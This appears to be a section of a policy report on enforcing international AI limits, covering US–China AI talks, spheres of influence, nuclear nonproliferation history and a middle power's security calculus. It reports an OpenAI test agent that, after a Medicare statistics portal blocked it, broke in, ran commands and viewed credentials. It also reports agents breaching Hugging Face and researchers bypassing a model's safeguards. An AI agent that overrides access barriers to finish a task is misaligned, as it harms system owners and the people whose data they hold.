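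The United States and China both described their new relationship as one of "strategic stability", but they seem to have meant different things by it. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Liu (2026) finds that the White House emphasised trade and new boards to manage it, while Beijing emphasised respect for its core interests, above all Taiwan, which the American fact sheet left out. She concludes that China enjoys being treated as America's equal but wants "stability without assuming the costs of enforcement". She cites Iran, where Washington wanted help in solving a crisis and Beijing preferred to call for dialogue. If she is right, China is likely to stand aside when a limit has to be enforced, even one it has signed.

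The two sides discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on the 21st. Xi then visited Washington. The official American account is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its main commitments on AI. The two countries established a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. (Super intelligence is simply the Trump administration's name for AI, so the title does not mean that the talks are confined to systems smarter than humans.)

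Neither the United States nor China accepted a limit on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced an incident channel but that their summit produced no major breakthroughs.

The channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting serious AI incidents still needed work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that one trigger for a report could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Recently, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.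 The channel would not oblige either Washington or Beijing to warn Australia.

In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* says he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Five days after the speech was reported, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips.

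Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese government also announced more cooperation on AI and plans for an "action plan" on the wider relationship. Neither statement specifies a capability or an amount of computation that anyone would give up.

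Bessent reported the most specific result in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would be broader than the 2024 affirmation by Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a minister's summary on television is weaker evidence than a joint text, and such a rule would govern how the two armed forces use AI without restricting what their laboratories build. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

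Trump went further on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would do "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. A day earlier, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had described him as rejecting global rules. These positions can be reconciled, because a president who dislikes universal institutions might still accept rules that he and one other leader control, as they would in a two-power concert.

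Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November for the first summit of the three presidents. Their statement, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risk, and none is about AI. The closest it comes to enforcement is a promise of dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, with no timetable. China still refuses to negotiate three-way cuts in nuclear weapons, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

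By coincidence, the three presidents met in Shenzhen 206 years to the day after three other powers signed the Troppau protocol, which claimed a right to correct dangerous states by force. The presidents, however, declared that the principle of state consent was "of paramount importance". They were complaining about the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest, and they may not apply the principle to anyone else. But a government in Belmar's position would quote it back to them.

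By late November, the two strongest AI powers had agreed to talk, to warn each other about some incidents, and to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They had not agreed to limit their own training runs or anyone else's, to inspect each other, or to act together against a third country.

MacCarthy and Schonander would not regard this as a failure, because they want the dialogue to stay a regular exchange between technical experts, with no bargaining and no attempt at arms control until the two sides trust each other more. They partly blame mismatched delegations for the disappointing talks in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards trade. They also want export controls kept out of the talks.

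That is probably the right design for now, and it addresses the most important part of the model. Governments that run the same tests on the same AI models, and tell each other when something goes wrong, are more likely to reach similar estimates of r. They may also find that they disagree, or that the tests are reassuring. In each case, they would learn whether a common limit was worth negotiating before they had to decide who should enforce it.

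The thaw relies heavily on Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi they were never going to have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, and his party lost control of Congress in November. He and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs the main unresolved issue and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. If they agree on AI guardrails, smaller states will want to know whether the rules cover only American and Chinese laboratories or also commit the two countries to act against laboratories elsewhere.

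## Could each great power police its own sphere of influence?

The United States and China may never agree to act together against a Chinese client such as Belmar, but they might agree that China should deal with it. China would then stop Belmar's training run by whatever means it chose, and the United States would stay out.

Nobody seems to have proposed using spheres of influence to enforce limits on AI, so anyone judging the idea has to infer how it would work from the general theory of spheres and from how the superpowers controlled their allies during the Cold War.

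### How a sphere differs from a concert

In a concert, the great powers decide jointly what to do about each offender, whereas in a system of spheres each power is responsible for the conduct of its own client states. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argues in *The New Spheres of Influence* (2020) that the whole world became an American sphere after the Cold War, and that Washington now has to accept Chinese and Russian spheres.

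The powers would not need a signed agreement. In *Spheres of influence in international politics*, Paul Keal infers a tacit bargain from how the United States and the Soviet Union behaved. Neither publicly recognised the other's sphere, but both acted as if they did, and each learned what the other would tolerate. His article *Contemporary understanding about spheres of influence* (1983) gives the example of Czechoslovakia, which the Soviet Union invaded in 1968. Washington denounced the invasion but let it happen. American troops had landed in the Dominican Republic three years earlier, and Washington and Moscow justified their interventions with similar doctrines. Allison adds that Eisenhower also stood by when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, because no president would risk a nuclear war over Eastern Europe.

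Policing separate spheres would let the United States and China avoid joint operations, but they would still need joint rules. A tacit rule can keep two armies apart because everyone can see an invasion, but it could not set a compute threshold. The two countries would have to negotiate a number, agree on when to change it, and show each other that they had applied it.

Policing AI would also take unusually deep control, because a limit on AI governs what a university may do with its own computers. In *Squaring the Circle on Spheres of Influence* (2022), the political scientists Lindsey O'Rourke and Joshua Shifrinson define a sphere of influence as dominance over weaker states' foreign policy, and say that a power which also determines their domestic policy has an empire. By that definition, China would need something close to an empire in Belmar. The Ideas Letter's *Spheres of Illusion*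 (2026) uses a looser definition that includes some domestic decisions.

### Why two rivals might prefer it

O'Rourke and Shifrinson make the best general case for spheres of influence, although they say they are weighing the benefits, not recommending the policy. When boundaries are recognised, each power knows which moves will provoke the other, so the two are less likely to blunder into war. A dominant power can also use rewards or threats to keep its clients from fighting one another.

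Much of this applies to AI. China already has leverage over Belmar, because it buys the country's minerals and could stop. It probably knows more about Belmar than the United States does, through its officers at the naval base and the firms that do business there. And if China acts alone, the two rivals don't have to share intelligence or plan an attack together.

Spheres would also remove China's temptation to leave enforcement to the United States, since China would gain nothing by waiting if the United States stayed out of China's sphere. China might also find it less burdensome to pressure a client quietly than to take part in a joint operation.

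But if China saw little danger in Belmar's model, it would still shelter Belmar, and the United States would have promised not to interfere. Spheres, like a concert, depend on both patrons taking the danger seriously, but they leave fewer ways to respond if one doesn't.

### How the United States restrained its allies

Contrary to the usual view, Gene Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West Germany from 1954 to 1969, that a state under a superpower's protection may still want its own bomb. It can never be certain that its protector will still be there in 20 years, so it may want the bomb as insurance. The protector therefore has to threaten to leave if work on the bomb continues, and promise to stay if the work stops. Nicholas Miller, whose research on sanctions supports a similar point about dependence, notes in his review of the study (*Article Review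 50*, 2016) that Gerzhoy counts 12 of 27 American clients as having explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

West Germany's leaders were interested in a bomb even though the country had hundreds of thousands of American troops, a treaty guarantee and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Gerzhoy finds that they backed down because Washington combined threats of military abandonment with assurances, including a plan for a jointly controlled nuclear force. When the Johnson administration dropped the plan, Bonn considered nuclear weapons again. It signed the NPT in 1969. Miller finds the history convincing but says it doesn't settle how much reassurance an ally needs, since troops and consultation do not seem to have been enough.

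American troop withdrawals helped prompt South Korea to seek nuclear weapons, and the United States then had to stop it. President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 American officials threatened to block finance for a nuclear power station and warned that the whole security relationship was at risk. Park cancelled the purchase early the next year. Then President Carter announced that all American ground troops would leave, which revived Korean interest in a bomb. He suspended the withdrawal in 1979.

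Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and the United States had to stop it twice. Under American pressure, Taiwan promised in 1976 to give up work on extracting plutonium, but its scientists secretly resumed it. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it needed American weapons and American fuel for its power stations.

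These successes took years and depended on good intelligence. Even so, small experiments still took place. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched some uranium in 2000. Neither experiment brought the country close to a bomb, but those enforcing a limit on AI might have to detect projects that small if training methods keep improving.

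### How the Soviet Union restrained its allies, except China

The Soviet Union had even more control over Eastern Europe. It supplied the region's reactors and their fuel, generally took the used fuel back so that nobody could extract plutonium from it, and kept troops in several countries. None of the region's countries built a bomb, though Romania, the least obedient, secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1985.

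China was different because it had its own scientists and uranium, and its leaders were willing to lose the alliance. In 1957 Moscow agreed to help it build nuclear weapons and promised to provide a sample bomb. In 1959 Moscow refused to deliver the bomb, and in 1960 it withdrew its advisers, the kind of abandonment that Washington later threatened in Seoul. Having carried out its threat, Moscow had little leverage left over China.

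A client can also find another patron. In *Interests, ideologies, and great power spheres of influence*, Resnick (2022) examines how the United States worked with Yugoslavia after its 1948 break with Stalin, and how the Soviet Union became Cuba's patron in the early 1960s. The patron can disappear, too. Moscow persuaded North Korea to join the NPT in 1985 by offering it power reactors, but the Soviet Union collapsed before building them.

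A patron is therefore most likely to succeed when its client needs something that nobody else will supply, when it discovers the forbidden work early, and when the client believes both the threat and the promise. For AI, early discovery may be the hardest condition to meet. The United States had months to argue with South Korea about a French plant that had not been built. Belmar could break a low limit within days, so China would have to control what Belmar did with its chips before any run began.

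### Whose AI sphere is each country in?

If spheres of influence followed the supply of AI chips, the American sphere would cover nearly everyone who can legally buy them. China exports few AI chips, and its most obvious customers are the countries that the United States bars from buying American ones, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. But Russia has far more nuclear warheads than China and would not let China police it.

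*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes the United States and China as emerging "digital empires". Britain, Canada, Japan and other middle powers depend on AI companies that are largely foreign-owned. Although these countries can choose their own laws, they can't easily replace their suppliers.

The closest thing to a formal American sphere in AI is Pax Silica, a supply-chain group that the State Department announced in 2025. It began with a handful of countries, and by June its members included the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Israel, India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Argentina and Kazakhstan (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). Its stated aims include protecting sensitive technology and reducing dependence that others could exploit (Evertiq's *US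 launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026)). In November, ten countries, including the United States and India, signed a further declaration on safeguarding these supply chains together (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)).

Pax Silica does not limit AI development. Its leading official, US undersecretary of state for economic affairs Jacob Helberg, said in June that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". But the group includes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies are hard to replace in chipmaking. If American policy changed, Washington could use the group to organise a refusal to supply chips.

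The group also shows how poorly AI supply matches geography. Its members Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines are all in the region China would be most likely to claim. Allison pointed out in 2020 that China was the largest trading partner of every other major East Asian country. These states rely on the United States for AI chips and on China for much of their trade, so each power could hurt them, and neither power could easily accept the other as their sole supervisor.

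Washington makes its clearest territorial claim in the Western Hemisphere. The Trump administration oversaw the forcible removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and has expanded military operations in the Caribbean. Brookings' *Redrawing global boundaries* describes the policy behind these actions, the "Trump Corollary" to the 1823 Monroe Doctrine, as asserting American primacy and keeping hostile outside powers away. Few people would doubt that the United States might use force to stop an AI training run in Latin America.

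It is much less clear that Washington would grant China the same freedom in Asia. Inkstick's *In Trump 2.0, Where Is US Policy Toward China Headed?* asks whether the Trump administration wants to accommodate other spheres or only to extend its own. The administration's security strategy says the United States also has interests to defend in the Indo-Pacific. When Responsible Statecraft asked 14 experts where an American sphere in the Pacific should end and a Chinese one begin, it had to tell them to assume that the administration was serious about spheres.

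China does not claim to want a sphere of influence either. Replying to Allison, Zhou (2020) argues in *A stronger China has no reason to seek a sphere of influence* that Russia is dominant in Central Asia and India in South Asia, which leaves only East Asia for a Chinese sphere. Chinese officials have long distrusted the concept because foreign empires once carved up their country. The American scholar Lyle Goldstein thinks the United States and China should recognise spheres anyway, to reduce the risk of war over places such as Taiwan (Brown University's *Reconceptualizing Spheres of Influence with China*). Brookings' *Why spheres of influence are useless* argues that spheres are economically and strategically untenable for both countries.

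Even if the great powers agreed on the borders of their spheres, they could still dispute who should police some AI data centres. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, uses American chips, some of them in Malaysia. If Malaysia were in China's sphere and enforcement depended on where the chips are, China would police its own companies with no American oversight. If it depended on where the chips came from, the United States would police a data centre in China's sphere.

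### Taiwan, India and the Gulf states

Taiwan is the hardest place to assign to either sphere. TSMC's factories there supply the United States and also make the Nvidia chips that Washington licenses for sale to China. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, while the United States sells Taiwan weapons but has never said for certain whether it would fight to defend the island.

If Taiwan fell within China's sphere, the United States would give its rival control of the chip factories that American AI companies depend on. If it fell within the American sphere, Beijing would have to accept American authority over what it considers Chinese territory. During the Cold War, the superpowers could tolerate some ambiguity about places like Yugoslavia. A limit on AI allows less ambiguity because somebody has to inspect the factories and count the chips.

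AI could also make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI using chips from Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider. A limit that applied equally to both powers would reduce that fear, provided China could check the chips. The two powers would probably have to supervise Taiwan's factories jointly, with Taiwan's agreement, and so would be acting as a concert at the industry's most important site.

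India accepts neither power as its patron. It belongs to Pax Silica and wants American chips, but that does not mean it would let the United States decide which models Indian companies may train. India refused to join the NPT and tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. Washington imposed sanctions after the 1998 tests, lifted most of them by the end of 2001, and in 2008 helped India win an exemption from international restrictions on nuclear trade. Indian leaders might reasonably expect to outlast American pressure over AI as well.

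The other possibility is to treat India as a patron. The Ideas Letter quotes a forecast in which India dominates South Asia while competing with China for influence there. But Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and close ties to China, would have to fall within either India's sphere or China's. Each additional patron would also add a set of inspectors whom all the others would have to trust.

The Gulf states provide the best evidence that a patron can use AI chips as leverage. The Biden administration worried about links between China and G42, a large technology company in the United Arab Emirates. It held up licences for Nvidia chips until G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the talks took months and frustrated most of those involved. Gerzhoy found the same pattern in West Germany, where the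 leverage was military protection.

In return, the Emirates got membership of Pax Silica in January 2026 and American technology for one of the world's largest data-centre hubs, which they are now building. Their trade with Iran exposed them to tariffs that Trump was threatening that month, but Helberg said he was "very confident" in the relationship (Varghese, in *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*). This suggests that a valuable client can expect some leniency.

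The bargain with G42 would be harder to repeat once the new data centres are running. Washington could stop sending chips, but the Emirates would keep those they had. They could also turn to China, a major buyer of Gulf oil. That threat is weak for now, but if Chinese chip production grew, Beijing would have to turn away a rich customer to help Washington discipline it under a system of recognised spheres.

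### Work hidden in client states

Spheres of influence would give each great power a place to cheat. Suppose China has agreed to the limit and is responsible for enforcing it in Laos. A Chinese laboratory could put its chips in a Lao data centre, run the forbidden training remotely from China, and bring the model back over a network. Laos exports hydroelectric power and depends heavily on Chinese loans, so it would have the electricity and little ability to refuse. Because the United States would have promised to stay out of Laos, the training would be easier to hide there than in China. An American company could do the same in Central America.

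States have hidden forbidden military work abroad before. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks or an air force, so between the mid-1920s and 1933 the German army secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk and tank crews near Kazan, both in the Soviet Union. In 1962 the Soviet Union tried to install nuclear missiles in Cuba before the United States noticed. American spy planes photographed the missiles because the United States did not treat Cuba as off limits.

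Spy satellites might miss a small data centre in Laos, and could not show who was using a large one. If the United States discovered prohibited AI work there, China could blame a rogue company and promise to deal with it. Laos would have become a target because of a project it did not control.

The United States would also have to rely on China's word about client states that obeyed the limits. Suppose American officials think there is a 10 percent chance that China is hiding a project in Laos. If Chinese inspectors would report no violation whether or not the project existed, their report should leave the estimate at 10 percent. If American inspectors took part and had an 80 percent chance of finding a hidden project, a clean result would lower the estimate to about 2 percent. China would have the same difficulty with American reports from Mexico.

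The superpowers faced this problem when they wrote the NPT. America's European allies wanted their own organisation, Euratom, to inspect their nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not trust West Germany's partners to inspect West Germany. The identical drafts that the superpowers submitted in 1967 left the article on inspections blank. Under a compromise signed in 1973, Euratom kept its inspectors, but the IAEA could check their findings and take its own measurements.

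A similar compromise might work for AI. China could put pressure on Belmar and Laos, and the United States on Mexico, while joint or international teams inspected the data centres in all three countries. Each patron would have to let the other's inspectors into its sphere and into its own laboratories, where the most dangerous work is likely to happen.

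## What happens to the security of the states being policed?

Joint inspections might help Washington and Beijing trust each other, but Laos and Belmar would have their own security problems. A government deciding whether to accept a limit on AI has to consider ordinary threats, such as invasion, as well as the danger of superintelligence. Whether the limit makes its people safer depends on who their enemies are and who else it binds.

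### What a policed state would gain

Arvenia, the hypothetical middle power that signs the agreement, could switch off every AI chip it owns and still suffer if an American or Chinese laboratory lost control of a system. A limit that stopped those laboratories would protect Arvenia from a disaster it could not prevent alone.

Australia had a minor experience of this kind on 18 June 2026, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on the internet by itself. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the agent had to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It tried a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent broke in, ran commands, looked at internal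 files and login credentials, and saved its own files on the server.

OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, told ABC radio that the impact was "relatively minor, but the incident is very serious", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026).

OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI only emailed a publicly available address. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never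 have discovered the breach without the email, and that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents.

Australia is a rich country and a close American ally, but it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Australia is now considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI has since monitored its training models in real time and told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. Faster warnings are useful, but governments still receive them only after the harm has occurred.

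A one-sided limit would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI could have carried on while Australia accepted restrictions. A symmetric limit might have stopped OpenAI from training the new model. But MIRI's draft would leave existing models in use, and some of those can also break into a poorly protected website, so a limit on training would protect Australia more from future systems than from existing ones.

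A limit could also spare a policed state an arms race with its neighbours. Argentina and Brazil both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and each worried about the other's. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and both later joined the NPT. Their relations had already improved by then, so inspections may be harder to arrange between more hostile states. But two governments that are building AI weapons mainly because they fear each other would both save money if they could stop together.

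A symmetric limit also slows the growth of the gap between Arvenia and the great powers. The leading American laboratories already have far more computing power than Arvenia could afford. If better AI means better weapons, every year without a limit leaves Arvenia easier to coerce. A one-sided limit would widen the gap, because only the enforcing powers could keep building better AI.

### What it would give up

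AI can help a small army spot incoming drones, defend its networks and search satellite images. Under the MIRI draft, Arvenia could keep its existing models but would not be free to train a better one, even if its enemies found new ways to attack.

Inspections would expose some of Arvenia's secrets. In January 1999, American officials admitted that US spies had worked undercover on the UN teams that inspected Iraq's weapons. A month earlier, the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq, and their targets included Saddam Hussein's security forces. Anyone planning to attack Arvenia would find its register of chip locations useful.

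Arvenia could also be attacked by mistake. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely over suspected weapons programmes, and American investigators later found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. Evidence about the use of AI chips might be even harder to interpret.

The other loss is independence from foreign suppliers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for the company. The order did not give specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had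 no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its claim is right, the order took a model away from allies without denying a rival much.

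For years, the United States had concentrated on controlling the chips and tools needed to make AI. Its restrictions on Anthropic's models were the first known use of American export controls to regulate a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The restrictions also applied to allies, and The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries affected. The European Commission said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

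Washington lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. A group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

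The suspension probably did little lasting damage, because the models were only three days old and Anthropic's older ones remained available. A similar suspension would be much more serious ten years into a one-sided limit, when Arvenia's hospitals and armed forces might depend on foreign models that it wasn't allowed to replace with its own. Under a symmetric limit, Arvenia could keep copies of open-weight models, which would not fall far behind the best closed ones if everyone stopped training better models.

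### Arvenia's hostile neighbour

Now suppose that Arvenia has a stronger neighbour, Corland, which claims one of its provinces. Without any limit on AI, Arvenia's government thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years and a 10 percent chance that Corland will conquer it. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it can add the two figures to get a total risk of 20 points. (This ignores the small chance that both happen.)

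This example assumes that a symmetric limit cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 2 percent, because it covers all the leading developers, and that a one-sided limit cuts it only to 9 percent, because it exempts the developers most likely to build superintelligence. The effect on the risk of conquest depends on Corland's position.

If Corland is another policed state, inspectors visit both countries. Corland is richer and would probably have won an AI race between them, so we assume that Arvenia's risk of conquest falls to 8 percent. Corland could still bomb Arvenia's data centre on the pretext of stopping a forbidden project, but the council could penalise it afterwards.

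If Corland is an enforcing power, it has inspectors inside Arvenia and can veto any penalty for attacking Arvenia. We assume that the risk of conquest rises to 15 percent under a symmetric limit. Under a one-sided limit, we assume 25 percent, because Corland's weapons also keep improving while Arvenia's AI is restricted.

Corland is a client of an enforcing power, so it has no veto, but its patron can use one on its behalf. The patron might also ignore Corland's violations or tell Corland what inspectors learn in Arvenia. The assumed risk is 12 percent under a symmetric limit. It rises to 16 percent under a one-sided limit, because the patron could then supply Corland with AI that Arvenia could not build or buy.

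| Corland's position | Symmetric limit (catastrophe + conquest) | One-sided limit (catastrophe + conquest) |
|---|---|---|
| Another policed state | 2 + 8 = 10 | 9 + 8 = 17 |
| An enforcing power's client | 2 + 12 = 14 | 9 + 16 = 25 |
| An enforcing power | 2 + 15 = 17 | 9 + 25 = 34 |
| No limit | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

On these numbers, a symmetric limit makes Arvenia safer in all three cases, while a one-sided limit does so only if Corland is policed too.

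These numbers are invented, and different ones could change the answer. The symmetric limit removes four-fifths of the risk of catastrophe. If Corland is an enforcing power, the limit also adds 5 percentage points to the risk of conquest, so Arvenia is better off only if it thought the original risk of catastrophe was above 6.25 percent. If Corland is a client, the threshold is 2.5 percent. A government that thinks superintelligence is very unlikely would therefore be sensible to refuse even a symmetric limit if its enemy helped enforce it.

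For a one-sided limit, which removes only a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, the break-even point is a 60 percent risk if Corland is a client. If Corland is an enforcing power, no estimate of that risk is high enough to justify the limit. Even if catastrophe were otherwise certain, the limit would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points and increase the risk of conquest by 15.

The benefit of policing both countries is less certain than the table suggests, because Arvenia might have been relying on better software to make up for its smaller army. If that software had kept its risk of conquest at 4 percent, its total risk without a limit would be 14 points. The symmetric limit would still reduce the total to 10, but the one-sided limit would raise it to 17.

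Some real governments are in similar positions. Under a US–China arrangement, Taiwan and Cuba would each have a hostile enforcing power next door, while South Korea faces North Korea, which has a defence treaty with China. Arvenia's government might also consider extinction worse than conquest, which would make the limit more attractive. But a leader who expects an invasion within five years may give little weight to a catastrophe that could come in 20.

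### What the nuclear powers promised

The enforcing powers could offer Arvenia a security assurance, which is a promise either not to attack it or to help it if someone else does. They made such promises to persuade other countries to give up nuclear weapons.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 255 on 19 June 1968, 12 days before the NPT opened for signature. It recognised that if a country without nuclear weapons was attacked or threatened with them, the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, "would have to act immediately" under the UN Charter. It also welcomed the intention of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to help such a country if it had joined the treaty.

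These assurances did not cover a conventional invasion. The three governments also made no promise to refrain from using nuclear weapons themselves, and any permanent member could veto action by the Security Council. India, which had sought protection after China's first nuclear test in 1964, abstained on the resolution and never joined the NPT.

Resolution 984, which the Council adopted unanimously on 11 April 1995, went further. It took note of statements by all five recognised nuclear powers. China promised never to use nuclear weapons against a country that had none. The other four made the same promise to NPT members, with an exception for a country that attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear-armed state. All five also promised to bring a nuclear attack or threat to the Council and seek help for the victim. A month later, NPT members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

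No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so the promise not to use them has held. Deterrence and fear of the consequences may explain that better than the resolution does. The promise of help has a worse record. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin warned anyone who interfered of consequences they had never seen and put his nuclear forces on alert. The Security Council could not even condemn the invasion, because Russia vetoed the draft resolution.

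### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine had a more specific promise. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were left on Ukrainian territory. On 5 December 1994, Ukraine joined the NPT, and it signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, the United States and Britain the same day. The three powers made six commitments:

1. They would respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
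2. They would not threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter.
3. They would not use economic pressure to make it give up its sovereign rights for their benefit.
4. They would seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it became the victim of aggression, or the object of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used".
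5. They would not use nuclear weapons against it, with much the same exception as in Resolution 984.
6. They would consult if questions arose about these commitments.

American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a military commitment like the one the United States gives its NATO allies. The text did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine.

The last warheads left Ukraine for Russia in 1996. In 2014 Russia seized and annexed Crimea. Ukraine asked for the consultations that the memorandum promised, and American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris on 5 March. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in Paris but did not join them. He later claimed that Russia's only obligation was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with the first three commitments. Russia launched its full invasion in 2022.

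The United States and Britain kept their modest promises. They imposed sanctions and sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, which was far more help than the memorandum required. But because this help was voluntary, they could withdraw it. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week while it pressed Ukraine to negotiate.

### Did Ukraine have a deterrent to give up?

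Ukraine may not have had a usable nuclear deterrent, though many people conclude that it should have kept its weapons. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued as early as 1993 that only a nuclear deterrent would reliably protect it from Russia. However, Moscow controlled the launch codes for the warheads on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine built missiles, and its engineers might eventually have replaced the controls. But it lacked the facilities to produce fuel for new warheads, and the old ones needed maintenance that only Russia could easily provide.

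The warheads were a doubtful deterrent, and keeping them would also have been risky. The United States and Russia both wanted them gone, and Ukraine's economy was collapsing. Ukraine might have faced sanctions, or a Russian attack before the weapons were ready to use. By agreeing to give them up in 1994, it got a weak promise, but also American money and Russian fuel for its power stations.

I think this counter-argument is mostly right about 1994, but it doesn't make the promise any better.

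Arvenia's position is similar in some ways. Its 12,000 chips do not deter Corland today, and its company is a long way from the frontier. It would give up the chance of a useful defence later, which is easy to undervalue because nobody can say how much it would be worth. Under the MIRI draft's withdrawal rule, Arvenia could not easily get that chance back by leaving.

### Libya after 2003

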